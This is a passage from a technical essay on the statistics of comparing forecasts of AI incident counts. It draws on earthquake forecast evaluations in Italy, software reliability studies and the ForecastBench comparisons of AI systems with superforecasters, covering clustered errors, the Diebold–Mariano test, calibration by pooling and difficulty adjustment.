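The simplest remedy is to calculate A's lead across all deployments in a quarter and treat the result as one observation. The variation between quarters then measures the uncertainty. This allows for any pattern of dependence within a quarter, even if the shared causes are unknown. But a year of data from 1,000 deployments provides only four observations. In the example, a typical 95 percent interval for A's lead after a year would extend about 1.8 on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to show that A is better.

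If scorers know which deployments share a cause, they can treat each cause as one observation. Suppose the deployments are divided equally among four model families, each with the same mixture of quiet and busy deployments and its own independent shock. The standard deviation of A's quarterly lead falls from 1.13 to 0.57, and A loses in only about 2 percent of quarters. Evidence that different models make similar mistakes suggests that assuming full independence is too optimistic. With a correlation of 0.5 between the families' shocks, the standard deviation would be 0.89.

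A clustered standard error applies the same idea without averaging the data first. Let d be B's penalty minus A's for one deployment in one quarter, and let d̄ be the average of all n such differences. The scorer assigns each difference to a cluster, such as all deployments of one model family in one quarter, and estimates the variance of d̄ as

(1/n²) Σ over clusters (Σ within the cluster (d − d̄))².

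The usual formula squares each deviation separately, which leaves out the covariances. Adding the deviations in a cluster before squaring includes them. If every difference in a cluster is above average, for example, the squared sum is large.

This method requires many independent clusters. With few clusters, the variance estimate is usually too small. With only one quarter and one cluster, the deviations from d̄ add up to zero, so the estimated variance is zero even though the uncertainty is greatest.

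Choosing the clusters is also difficult. Clustering by underlying model would have been wrong for Anthropic's three changes, which affected only some products. Clustering by software version would have grouped Waymo's Phoenix and San Francisco events, although different roadworks exposed the weakness in each city. Clusters that are too broad leave few observations, while clusters that are too narrow treat dependent deployments as independent. When the shared causes are uncertain, it is safer to use the whole period as the cluster.

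### The Diebold–Mariano test

Periods can also depend on one another, since an unfixed fault continues into the next quarter. The Diebold–Mariano test allows for this dependence. Brehmer and colleagues use it to compare earthquake forecasts. They first add up the scores of all map cells on each day, so they don't need to model how the cells depend on one another.

For AI incidents, let dₜ be A's lead in period t, averaged over all deployments, and let d̄ be its average over T periods. The test statistic is

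z = √T · d̄ / σ̂, where σ̂² = γ̂(0) + 2 Σₗ₌₁ᴸ γ̂(l).

Here γ̂(0) is the ordinary variance of the leads, and γ̂(l) is the covariance between leads l periods apart:

γ̂(l) = (1/T) Σₜ₌ₗ₊₁ᵀ (dₜ − d̄)(dₜ₋ₗ − d̄).

The scorer chooses L so that leads more than L periods apart are approximately uncorrelated. If the two forecasters are equally good and T is large, z follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level.

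Positive correlation between periods can make a comparison take much longer. Suppose the correlation between A's leads is 0.5 for neighbouring quarters and halves with each additional quarter between them. The sum of covariances is then three times the ordinary variance, so the comparison needs about 33 quarters instead of 11.

Dividing the data into shorter periods does not avoid this problem. If the same shock lasts a whole quarter, monthly scoring gives three times as many observations, but the covariances between months make σ̂² three times the ordinary monthly variance. With many deployments, the three monthly observations contain no more information about A and B than one quarterly observation.

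Leads can be correlated over time even though luck is unpredictable by definition. The luck in one quarter is uncorrelated with the luck in the next if the information set includes all past counts and the periods do not overlap. But A and B may both ignore signs of a continuing fault. The true expected count should reflect those signs, so the two forecasters' model errors, and the difference between them, persist from quarter to quarter.

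The main limitation is the number of periods. Brehmer and colleagues say that a T in the low thousands is typically enough for the normal approximation. Daily earthquake forecasts reach 1,000 periods in under three years, but quarterly forecasts would take 250 years. With 12 quarters, the estimated covariances are unreliable, and σ̂² can even be negative. The test also assumes that the average lead stays the same over time. AI forecasting systems and the deployments they predict may both change several times in three years, so a three-year average may no longer describe the current systems.

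### Scoring totals and joint forecasts

Scoring each deployment separately cannot show whether a forecaster expects failures to happen together. Suppose two forecasters give the correct distribution of counts for every deployment, but one treats the deployments as independent and the other knows that a shared shock can make them fail together. Any score calculated for one deployment at a time will be the same for both forecasters.

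A fleet of 1,000 deployments, half quiet and half busy, has an expected total of 2,000 incidents per quarter. If the counts are Poisson and independent, the standard deviation of the total is about 45. With the shared shock, it is about 1,415. The forecaster who has the correct distribution for each deployment but ignores the dependence between them would put it at 67. The total exceeds 4,000 in about 9 percent of quarters, which this forecaster would consider practically impossible. An organisation that used this forecast to plan its incident handling for the whole fleet would be badly unprepared in those quarters.

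A scorer can therefore ask for a full distribution of the total and apply the logarithmic or ranked probability score to it. But this gives only one outcome per quarter, and errors on individual deployments can cancel out. A and B both predict a total of 2,000, so the score for the total cannot distinguish them, although A is much better at identifying which deployments will have more incidents.

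A joint forecast covers both questions by giving a probability for every combination of counts. Instead of listing them all, a forecaster could give a distribution for the total G and a distribution of counts for each value of G. The logarithmic score of the joint forecast is then the sum of a score for the total and a score for how the incidents are divided among deployments given that total.

The part for the distribution of incidents is useful in the running example because G does not affect it. Three-quarters of incidents are expected to come from busy deployments, whatever the value of G. A's forecasts imply 70 percent and B's imply 50 percent, which gives A an average advantage of about 0.12 per incident. With 1,000 deployments, A would be ahead on this part in almost every quarter. C, whose forecasts imply 67 percent, would also be ahead of B, because C's error is in the overall level.

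The Poisson score has some of the same advantage. Since A and B predict the same total, A's lead under the Poisson score is about 0.25G when there are many deployments, which is never negative. By the normal approximation, detecting this lead with 80 percent power takes about 4 quarters, compared with 11 under squared error. The advantage disappears when the forecasters predict different totals, as B and C do.

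It also depends on the shock changing every deployment's incident rate by the same factor. A faulty update to one model would change both the total number of incidents and the share from deployments using that model, so chance variation in the shared cause would again affect the comparison. A joint forecast would then need a separate shock for each model, and probably some correlation between the shocks. A few quarters of data are seldom enough to check such a forecast.

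## Earthquake forecasts as a test on clustered events

Earthquakes trigger more earthquakes, so their counts are dependent in much the same way as AI incident counts, but the earthquake record is long enough to show how the scores and tests behave in practice. Brehmer and colleagues compared five models that forecast the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in Italy over the next seven days. Each model gave an expected count for each of 8,993 grid cells every day from April 2005 to May 2020, which makes almost 50 million forecasts per model over 5,514 days.

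Only 262 earthquakes of this size occurred. Each fell within seven overlapping forecast weeks, so the observed counts add up to 1,834. At most one forecast in 27,000 was followed by an earthquake in its cell.

Three of the models, LM, FCM and LG, are named after their authors' initials. LM and FCM are epidemic-type aftershock models, a kind of self-exciting process, while LG models aftershocks differently. The other two models, SMA and LRWA, are weighted averages of these three. SMA updates its weights according to how well each model has fitted the data so far, and LRWA sets them by logistic regression.

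LM, FCM and LG had all been submitted to an Italian experiment run by the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international project that tests models on data recorded after their submission. The comparison by Brehmer and colleagues only partly meets that standard. Its record begins in 2005, but the papers describing LM and FCM date from 2010 and the one describing LRWA from 2023, so the modellers could have known some of the outcomes.

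### Why the two scores chose different winners

Brehmer and colleagues summed the penalties over all cells for each day, then averaged the daily totals. Lower scores are better. The last column is the information gain per earthquake, CSEP's usual measure, which is LM's lead under the Poisson score divided by the average observed count.

| Model | Poisson score | Squared error | LM's information gain per earthquake |
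|---|---|---|---|
| LRWA | 2.69 | 0.8421 | −0.053 |
| LM | 2.71 | 0.8407 | 0 |
| SMA | 2.73 | 0.8437 | 0.061 |
| FCM | 2.80 | 0.8459 | 0.253 |
| LG | 3.02 | 0.8465 | 0.925 |

LM is best under squared error and LRWA is best under the Poisson score, because most of the forecasts are tiny and squared error hardly distinguishes between tiny forecasts. Suppose one earthquake strikes a cell for which one model forecast 0.0001 and another 0.00001. Their squared errors are almost the same, 0.99980 and 0.99998, but their Poisson scores are 9.2 and 11.5, which strongly favours the model with the higher forecast. Squared error therefore depends mainly on the few cells and weeks with larger forecasts, usually during aftershock sequences, while the Poisson score also rewards a model for anticipating where isolated earthquakes will occur.

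LM does especially well at high decision thresholds, which is why it ranks first under squared error. Its forecasts are the highest overall, so it generally has the worst daily scores in weeks without earthquakes and often the best in weeks with them. LRWA does well at all thresholds. Each of the five models is best at some threshold, so no ranking holds under every consistent score.

Brehmer and colleagues prefer the Poisson score because it gives more weight to low thresholds, and people have to act on forecasts of damaging earthquakes when the expected count is still very low. An operator of AI systems may have higher thresholds for acting, since a precaution against minor incidents might be worthwhile only if several are likely.

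If LM and LG predict the same total number of earthquakes, LM's information gain of 0.925 over LG means that LM's forecasts were typically about 2.5 times as high as LG's at the places and times where earthquakes happened. Like the Poisson score, the information gain does not require the counts to follow a Poisson distribution, although it comes from a Poisson likelihood.

### Which differences are larger than luck

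Brehmer and colleagues tested the differences under the Poisson score by applying the Diebold–Mariano test to the daily totals. They included covariances up to six days apart because forecasts issued less than a week apart cover some of the same days. If each week's score difference were the sum of seven independent daily differences, leaving out the covariances would make the estimated variance of the average difference one-seventh of its true value.

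The tests could not separate three pairs of models: LRWA and LM (test statistic 1.17), LM and SMA (0.60), and LM and FCM (1.56). The two scores therefore disagree about first place between LRWA and LM, whose Poisson scores differ by no more than chance could explain. If LRWA's lead over LM and its variability stayed the same, the statistic would reach 1.96 with a record of about 42 years.

The other seven pairs differed significantly by the study's standard, a two-sided test at the 10 percent level. The result for LRWA and SMA is borderline, with a statistic of only 1.64. The other four models all beat LG, with statistics between 2.45 and 3.05.

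LM leads FCM by more than SMA does, but only SMA's lead is significant, with a statistic of 2.46. This is probably because SMA is partly an average of FCM's forecasts, so the two models' scores rise and fall together and the difference between them varies less. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.054 for the difference between LM and FCM, and about 0.026 for the difference between SMA and FCM.

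Six lags account for the overlapping weeks, but aftershock sequences can last for months. If a model makes the same mistake throughout a sequence, the score differences will be correlated for longer than six days and the test may overstate the evidence. LG performed well in quiet periods and worst during the central Italian sequences of 2009 and 2016, so much of the evidence against it may come from those two episodes.

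### The fault in the customary test

CSEP's usual T-test also compares models by their information gain per earthquake, but Brehmer and colleagues argue that it misstates the variance. The test calculates the variance only from the cells and weeks in which earthquakes occurred, and uses the number of earthquakes as the sample size. It leaves out variation in scores elsewhere and ignores dependence. If twenty aftershocks strike the same few cells in one week, a model that forecast high rates there gains on all twenty, and the T-test treats these gains as twenty independent successes.

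On the Italian data, every pair of models differs significantly under the T-test. The T-test statistic for LRWA and LM is 5.30, while the Diebold–Mariano statistic is 1.17.

A simulation shows that the larger figure is misleading. Each day, the researchers randomly gave FCM's forecast to one artificial model and LG's to the other. This makes the two artificial models equally good, so a two-sided test at the 10 percent level should find a difference in about 10 percent of repetitions. The T-test found one in 186 of 400, or 46.5 percent. Using only forecasts issued on Mondays removed the overlap, but the rate of false findings was still 53 percent. The Diebold–Mariano test gave p-values spread nearly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when two models are equally good. It could also still detect a difference, since it found LM better than each artificial model in all 400 repetitions.

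The researchers reassigned the forecasts each day, so the score differences in this simulation were uncorrelated from day to day, and the simulation is only a weak check on the choice of six lags. They also ran a version in which each cell kept the same assignment for the whole period, so that a model's advantage in one area could persist. In non-overlapping weeks, the Diebold–Mariano test again worked correctly and the T-test again found too many differences.

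Another objection to dividing a total score by the number of earthquakes is that this number is random, and Brehmer and colleagues pointed out in an earlier paper that dividing by a random number of events interferes with consistency. The division does not change which model is ahead on a single record, but over many records the true expected count would no longer have the best average score. Weighting penalties by the observed count causes the same problem. The objection also applies to an average score per AI incident.

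### Estimating calibration by pooling

The difference between two models' scores does not show whether either one predicts the right number of earthquakes. Checking calibration requires the average count among cases with the same forecast, but almost every forecast here is a different number. The forecasts could be grouped into bins, but the result would depend on the choice of bin edges.

Brehmer and colleagues instead let the data determine the groups, on the assumption that a higher forecast should never go with a lower average count. They put the cases in order of forecast and look for neighbours whose counts are in the wrong order. They replace those counts with their average, and continue until the averages never fall. This procedure is called the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. Here is an invented example with five deployments:

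| Forecast | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed count | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Pooled average | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The counts 3 and 2 are in the wrong order, so they become a pool with an average of 2.5. The next count, 1, is lower than 2.5, so it joins the pool and the average falls to 2. The pooled averages are the recalibrated forecasts. Plotting them against the original forecasts gives a reliability curve, which lies on the diagonal if the forecasts are calibrated. In this example, the lowest forecast was too high and the highest was too low.

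The score then divides as Siegert showed for Murphy's terms. The average squared error is 1.3 for the original forecasts, 0.4 for the recalibrated ones, and 2 for a constant forecast equal to the overall average. Miscalibration is 1.3 − 0.4 = 0.9, discrimination is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, and uncertainty is 2, so the score is 0.9 − 1.6 + 2 = 1.3.

With only five cases, the pooled averages mostly reflect luck, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would look somewhat miscalibrated. The researchers therefore simulated counts as if each model's forecasts were correct, and drew a band containing 90 percent of the resulting curves at each point. A calibrated model's actual curve should stay mostly inside its band.

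LM's curve stayed inside the bands, but those of FCM, LG and SMA often went outside. Apart from FCM, which often gave extremely small forecasts, the models tended to forecast too many earthquakes when their forecasts were low or moderate and too few when they were high. But the bands are probably too narrow. The simulation draws each count from its forecast's own distribution, independently across cells and days, so it doesn't reproduce aftershock clusters or the effect of counting each earthquake seven times.

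The published totals are enough to calculate the uncertainty term for the Poisson score, which is about 3.73. This is the score a model would have received if it had given every cell the same expected count every day, with the correct total. LRWA improves on this score by 1.04, LM by 1.02 and LG by 0.71. Each improvement equals the model's discrimination minus its miscalibration.

When the forecasts are scored by grid cell, LG's main problem is poor discrimination. When the researchers added up the forecasts for all of Italy and scored the weekly total, the five models ranked in the same order, but LG's main problem was miscalibration. They prefer to score individual cells because regional errors can cancel out in the total.

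CSEP's older tests of whether a model agrees with the data assume that the count in each cell follows a Poisson distribution. A model whose expected counts are all right can still fail these tests if the counts don't follow that distribution. Pooling avoids this assumption and also helps a modeller find the fault in a model. For example, multiplying all of LM's forecasts by four left its discrimination unchanged but greatly increased its miscalibration.

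### What carries over to AI incidents

An organiser comparing forecasts of AI incidents could use most of this design. The organiser could score every deployment on a fixed list, including those with no incidents, and keep a public archive of the original forecasts, as CSEP does, so that other researchers can apply new tests later. The Poisson score, the test on daily or weekly totals, and pooling could also be used. Issuing forecasts more often would add little evidence if the forecast periods overlap, as they do in the Italian data, where 5,514 forecast weeks cover only about 788 separate weeks.

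Earthquake forecasters have two advantages that forecasters of AI incidents lack. The geological process hardly changes over fifteen years, so a forecasting model's record in 2010 is still informative about its performance in 2020, whereas an AI deployment may run several different AI models within one year. Seismometers also detect nearly every Italian earthquake of magnitude 4 or more, but an AI incident enters a register only if someone notices and records it.

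A forecast of AI incidents can lead an operator to prevent them, whereas earthquake forecasts do not affect earthquakes. In the running example, suppose operators see Forecaster A's prediction of 2.8 for the busy deployments and add safeguards that halve the true expected count there from 3 to 1.5. A's average model error rises from 0.04 to about 0.87, while B's falls from 1 to about 0.63. B now has the better expected score because operators acted on A's more accurate warning. Keeping the forecasts sealed until the end of the period would prevent this, but the operators would lose the benefit of the warning.

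### A single sequence of software failures

Software reliability is a precedent for forecasting a process that does change. Programmers try to fix each fault after it causes a failure, so the failure rate should fall over time. Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models*, compared ten models on one sequence of 136 failures. After the first 35 failures, Abdel-Ghaly used each model to predict the time to the next one, updating the model with each new observation.

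Abdel-Ghaly also divided the same sequence into 55 intervals and used eight models to forecast the number of failures in each of the last 42. Squared error and the logarithmic score gave the same first four places but ordered the other four models differently. A Poisson-process version of the Jelinski–Moranda model, which assumes that all faults are equally likely to cause failures, came fifth under squared error and seventh under the logarithmic score. Only two of the eight models had a relative squared error below 1, which the measure's inventors expected of any useful model.

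The ranking of two models also reversed as failures accumulated. Abdel-Ghaly compared how well the original Jelinski–Moranda model and the Littlewood–Verrall model, which allows faults to differ, predicted the times between failures. The comparison used the ratio of the probability densities each model gave to all the outcomes so far, which is equivalent to the difference in their total logarithmic scores. After 95 failures, the ratio favoured Jelinski–Moranda by 6.5 to 1. After 135, it favoured Littlewood–Verrall by more than 800 to 1. Anyone who stopped the evaluation at 95 failures would have chosen the model that did worse on the rest of the sequence.

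Even the final ratio applies to only one program. The models' accuracy varied across the other failure records in the thesis, and Abdel-Ghaly concluded that none of the models could be trusted in every case.

Studying the fitted curve is also no substitute for testing predictions. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, tested a procedure for inferring how many times the true curve of expected failures switches between speeding up and slowing down. The procedure gave a single answer for only 22 of 200 simulated histories of one difficult kind, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

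Bev Littlewood, who supervised Abdel-Ghaly's thesis, later judged that the many newer models had improved accuracy only very slightly. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (Littlewood, 2025), a message to a system-safety mailing list, Littlewood recommends applying several existing models and checking their predictions against later failures, but agrees that published data are still scarce.

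## How AI forecasting systems are compared

Organisers of AI forecasting benchmarks rarely ask for counts. Most ask yes-or-no questions, collect a probability for each and average the Brier scores. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main benchmark that compares AI systems with expert human forecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that it issues 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, for example whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and conflict reports.

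Some yes-or-no questions in the datasets are based on counts. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a certain 30-day period than its recent 30-day average. The answer does not show the size of any increase.

### Forecasts of the same questions

When two systems answer the same questions, the noise cancels out of the expected difference between their Brier scores, just as it does for counts. For the first *ForecastBench* comparison, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave people and language models the same 200 questions. Superforecasters, people who had proved highly accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, scored best. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov list the results as 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.121 for the general public. The best language model scored 0.122 if it saw the human crowd's forecasts and 0.136 if it did not.

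Comparing forecasters on the same questions matters because scores often vary more between questions than between forecasters. In the study by Li and colleagues, the four Claude models' overall scores on recent questions were within 0.009 of one another, but Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Murphy attributes 62 percent of the variance in performance to question difficulty.

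Scoring systems on different sets of questions can distort a comparison. Murphy's own forecasting agent scored 73.3 on two batches of past ForecastBench questions, on an index where higher is better, while xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 70.5. But Grok had answered only the first batch, on which Murphy's agent scored 71.9. On the questions both systems answered, the gap shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.4 and is not statistically significant (p = 0.51).

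### How many questions a comparison needs

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov designed Foresight Arena to measure an agent's edge over the Polymarket price, which is the price's Brier score minus the agent's. If the agent reports p, the price is b and the true probability is q, the edge on one question has

expected value = (b − q)² − (p − q)², and variance = 4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

An agent that copies the price always has an edge of zero. The further an agent's forecasts are from the price, the more its result depends on luck.

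To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true average edge α with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, the number of questions must be at least

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² / α².

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov set q to 0.5 and the distance between p and b to 0.15. An edge of 0.02 then requires 348 resolved predictions, or 50 rounds of seven questions. An edge of 0.01 requires 1,392, and one of 0.005 requires 5,567. Their published leaderboard is a simulation that uses real models' names as labels, so it does not measure those models. Its three best agents had edges of 0.003 to 0.005 after 50 rounds, and none of these edges was significant.

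An edge of 0.02 is close to the most one could expect from such an agent. If the agent always departs from the price by 0.15, an edge that large requires the true probability to lie an average of about 0.14 from the price in the direction the agent chose. The agent's estimates of the price's error must therefore be almost exactly right on average.

The fourfold increase for an edge of 0.01 also depends on the departures staying at 0.15, so that the agent departs just as far but is less often right. If an agent's departures are correct on average, its edge equals its mean squared departure. A smaller edge then means smaller departures, and luck affects the scores less, so detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about 620 predictions.

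The formula assumes luck is independent across questions, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov consider reasonable for varied topics. But they choose markets with high trading volume and rising interest, so several questions in a round may concern the same election or war. If an agent makes the same bet on all of them, its edges on them will rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.1 between the edges in a round of seven questions, the variance is 1 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.6 times as large, and the comparison needs about 560 predictions, or 80 rounds. With a correlation of 0.3, it needs about 970, or 139 rounds.

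An analyst can allow for dependence within a round by treating each round as one observation, as with quarterly incident counts. This would not account for a news story that affects several rounds.

### Adjusting for difficulty

ForecastBench often has to compare forecasters who answered different questions. Its superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and answered none of the same questions as the latest models, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges. Comparing raw Brier scores would favour whoever had the easier questions.

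The benchmark therefore estimates each question's difficulty and subtracts it from the forecaster's penalty on that question. It then averages the results and adds a constant C, the average difficulty of all the questions. The constant restores the usual scale and doesn't affect the ranking.

For market questions on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores from the benchmark's public data and code. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters' raw Brier score was 0.0830 and the market price's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding the August 2026 value of C, 0.0769, gives an adjusted score of 0.0596.

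Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed-effects model:

penalty of forecaster f on question i = αf + γi + residual.

Here αf is the forecaster's general level of error and γi is the question's difficulty. The model can compare two forecasters who answered none of the same questions if they are linked through questions they share with other forecasters.

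Suppose superforecasters score 0.09 and an old AI model scores 0.12 on the 2024 questions. On the 2026 questions, the old model scores 0.15 and a new model scores 0.11. The superforecasters lead the old model by 0.03 and the new model leads it by 0.04, so the fixed-effects model puts the new model ahead of the superforecasters by 0.01.

If all forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting question difficulty from their scores leaves the ranking unchanged. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) proves this and confirms it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench data. If forecasters answer different questions, the adjustment can make the ranking considerably more accurate. In the institute's simulations, which Dominus cites, the rank correlation with forecasters' true ability was 0.91 for the adjusted score and 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score.

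### What the difficulty estimate includes

The market price is itself a forecast, so its expected squared error is the question's irreducible noise plus the market's own model error. An estimate of difficulty based on that error therefore reflects both, and for a single question it also depends on which outcome happened to occur.

Suppose the true probability is 0.9 and the market price is 0.8. The noise is then 0.09. The estimated difficulty is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Weighted by the true probability of each outcome, the estimate averages 0.10, which is the noise plus a market error of 0.01.

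Including luck in the measure of difficulty is useful because a surprising outcome increases both the forecaster's penalty and the market's. Subtracting the market's penalty therefore removes much of the luck from the forecaster's score.

The market's error is a bigger problem. A forecaster who always knew the true probability would have an expected adjusted score, before adding C, equal to minus the market's average error. If that error was 0.02 on one set of questions and 0.01 on another, two such forecasters, each scored on a different set, would appear to differ by 0.01.

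A difference of this kind could easily change the leaderboard. The best AI system in mid-2026, from the company Cassi AI, had an adjusted market score of −0.0220 before adding C, only 0.0047 better than the superforecasters. If the typical distance between the price and the true probability was 0.10 on the superforecasters' questions and slightly over 0.12 on Cassi's, that difference alone would explain the gap. We cannot check this directly because nobody knows the true probabilities.

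For dataset questions, the estimated difficulty includes errors that forecasters share. If most of them report 0.3 when the true probability is 0.5, that error adds 0.04 to the estimate.

An ageing model can also distort the difficulty estimates. In the earlier example, suppose outdated knowledge added 0.015 to the old model's score on the 2026 questions. The new model's lead over an up-to-date version of the old model would then be 0.025 instead of 0.04, and the superforecasters would be ahead of the new model by 0.005. ForecastBench limits this problem by excluding models from the estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

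Dominus tested whether forecasters' advantage over the market varies with difficulty. When the market's penalty rose by 1, the average forecaster's rose by only 0.67. Dominus interprets this as evidence that forecasters do relatively better on questions the market finds hard. But cautious forecasts can produce the same pattern even if every question is equally hard to predict. Suppose the price is always 0.9 and a forecaster always reports 0.8. The market's penalty is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while the forecaster's is 0.04 or 0.64, so the forecaster's penalty rises by 0.75 for each unit of the market's.

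Dominus also adjusted for the superforecasters having had fewer questions with prices near 0 or 1, which changed their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. This adjustment uses the prices themselves, so it cannot show whether prices were less accurate in one period than in another.

### The Brier Index

In March 2026 ForecastBench began ranking forecasters by the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

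On the index, perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50 percent scores 50. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because squared probabilities are hard to explain. They warn that a score of 70 does not mean the forecaster got 70 percent of the questions right.

ForecastBench first described its index as strictly proper, then corrected this after readers objected. With only one question, the index is 100 minus 100 times the absolute error, which rewards exaggerated probabilities. That incentive shrinks as questions are added and is already slight with ten independent questions. ForecastBench averages over hundreds of questions before taking the square root, so the index ranks systems in the same order as the Brier score.

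But because the index takes a square root, noise no longer cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Reducing a Brier score from 0.10 to 0.09 raises the index by 1.6 points, while reducing it from 0.20 to 0.19 raises it by 1.1. The same reduction in model error therefore raises the index less on noisier questions.

The index can also change while the forecasts stay the same. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported in April 2026 that superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions, against 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6. Dominus found that their adjusted score before adding C was unchanged at −0.0173, but C had risen by 37 percent. The adjusted score without C is therefore more useful for comparisons over time.

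### Likely parity with superforecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system performed best of these. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines several models. The institute tested the hypothesis of equal accuracy by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the data to see how much a result varies. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

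Under a normal approximation, a p-value of 0.41 corresponds to a gap of about a quarter of a standard error, and a p-value of 0.14 to a gap of about one standard error. The data are therefore consistent with equal accuracy and also with a modest lead for either side.

Cassi also became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The intervals Dominus calculated imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the difference between them, more than twice the observed difference. If the true difference were 0.0047, detecting it with 80 percent power would take roughly 40 times as many questions for both Cassi and the superforecasters. Market questions make up half of the overall score, so the overall comparison depends heavily on the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions.

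The institute says that its results are more consistent with parity between AI and human forecasters than with an AI lead. It adds that the ranking may change as more questions resolve, and that its statistical extrapolation from the 2024 human forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast*. It objected to comparing constantly improving AI systems with one set of human forecasts from 2024. It also pointed out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, although research has found that teams do better. In its view, many market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and are a poor test of forecasting the unusual problems its clients ask about.

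The age of the human forecasts matters mainly because it makes ForecastBench depend on the difficulty adjustment. The superforecasters also did not work as a team, so even a perfect comparison would show only that AI had matched their combined individual forecasts, and a team might be more accurate.

Metaculus avoids the extrapolation by running tournaments in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. Individual humans still took the top four places in the summer 2026 ranking.

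On both benchmarks, the best AI systems have roughly caught up with expert humans on this kind of question. In November, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. The results from ForecastBench and the summer tournament are stronger evidence that AI forecasters equal top humans than that they beat them.

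### Copying the market price

Good Judgment also asks whether the leading systems make their own forecasts or copy market prices. ForecastBench gives participants a market price from about ten days before the forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A system that copies the market has the same model error as the market, so it can score well without adding information.

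Dominus calculated that submitting the displayed price would have scored an index of 70.9 in August 2026. Submitting the more accurate price from the due date would have scored 72.3. Cassi scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6, so copying either price cannot explain their results.

Some of Cassi's and the superforecasters' lead over the market price could still be luck. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, the p-value was 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus argues that the uncorrected values are fair for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis.

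Vaticinus Research, whose authors also build forecasting systems, measured how much a forecast raises the average log-probability of the outcome when added to predictions that already use the price. The increase was about 0.001 for standard AI models and 0.09 for superforecasters in the 2024 round. The models' figure did not rise between 2024 and 2026. Submitted systems with their own research tools did somewhat better, although Vaticinus Research calls that evidence fragile. These results suggest that an AI system's advantage over the price comes more from searching for information than from a newer underlying model.

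### Quantile questions

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round and a set of quantile questions for autumn 2026, but it appears not to have released results from either by early December. The new round could provide a direct comparison on current questions, and the quantile questions would bring the benchmark closer to forecasting counts.

A quantile question asks for a number that the outcome has a stated chance of not exceeding. Bastani and colleagues give the example of the 95th percentile of the seven-day change in Apple's share price. If the forecast for quantile level τ is x and the outcome is y, a suitable penalty is

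τ(y − x) if y is above x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) otherwise.

At the 95th percentile, a forecast that is too low is penalized 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best report is the 95th percentile. For a count, twice the average of this penalty over all quantile levels equals the ranked probability score. A forecaster who gave many quantiles would therefore describe almost the whole distribution.

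A few quantiles are less informative when counts are small, because quantiles of a count are whole numbers. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution, deployments with expected counts of 0.4 and 0.6 both have a median of 0 and a 95th percentile of 2. If a benchmark used only those two quantiles, correct forecasts for the two deployments would be identical, although one has 50 percent more incidents on average.

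### How much forecast error is irreducible

If AI systems have caught up with the best humans, how much further they can improve depends partly on how much of the remaining error is noise. Daniel Reeves argues that there may be little room for improvement. In a 2010 study he co-wrote, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent on American football games and 6 percent on film revenues, perhaps because the simple models were already close to the limit of what anyone could predict. Scott Alexander describes this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* but disagrees with it, and puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top humans at about 70 percent.

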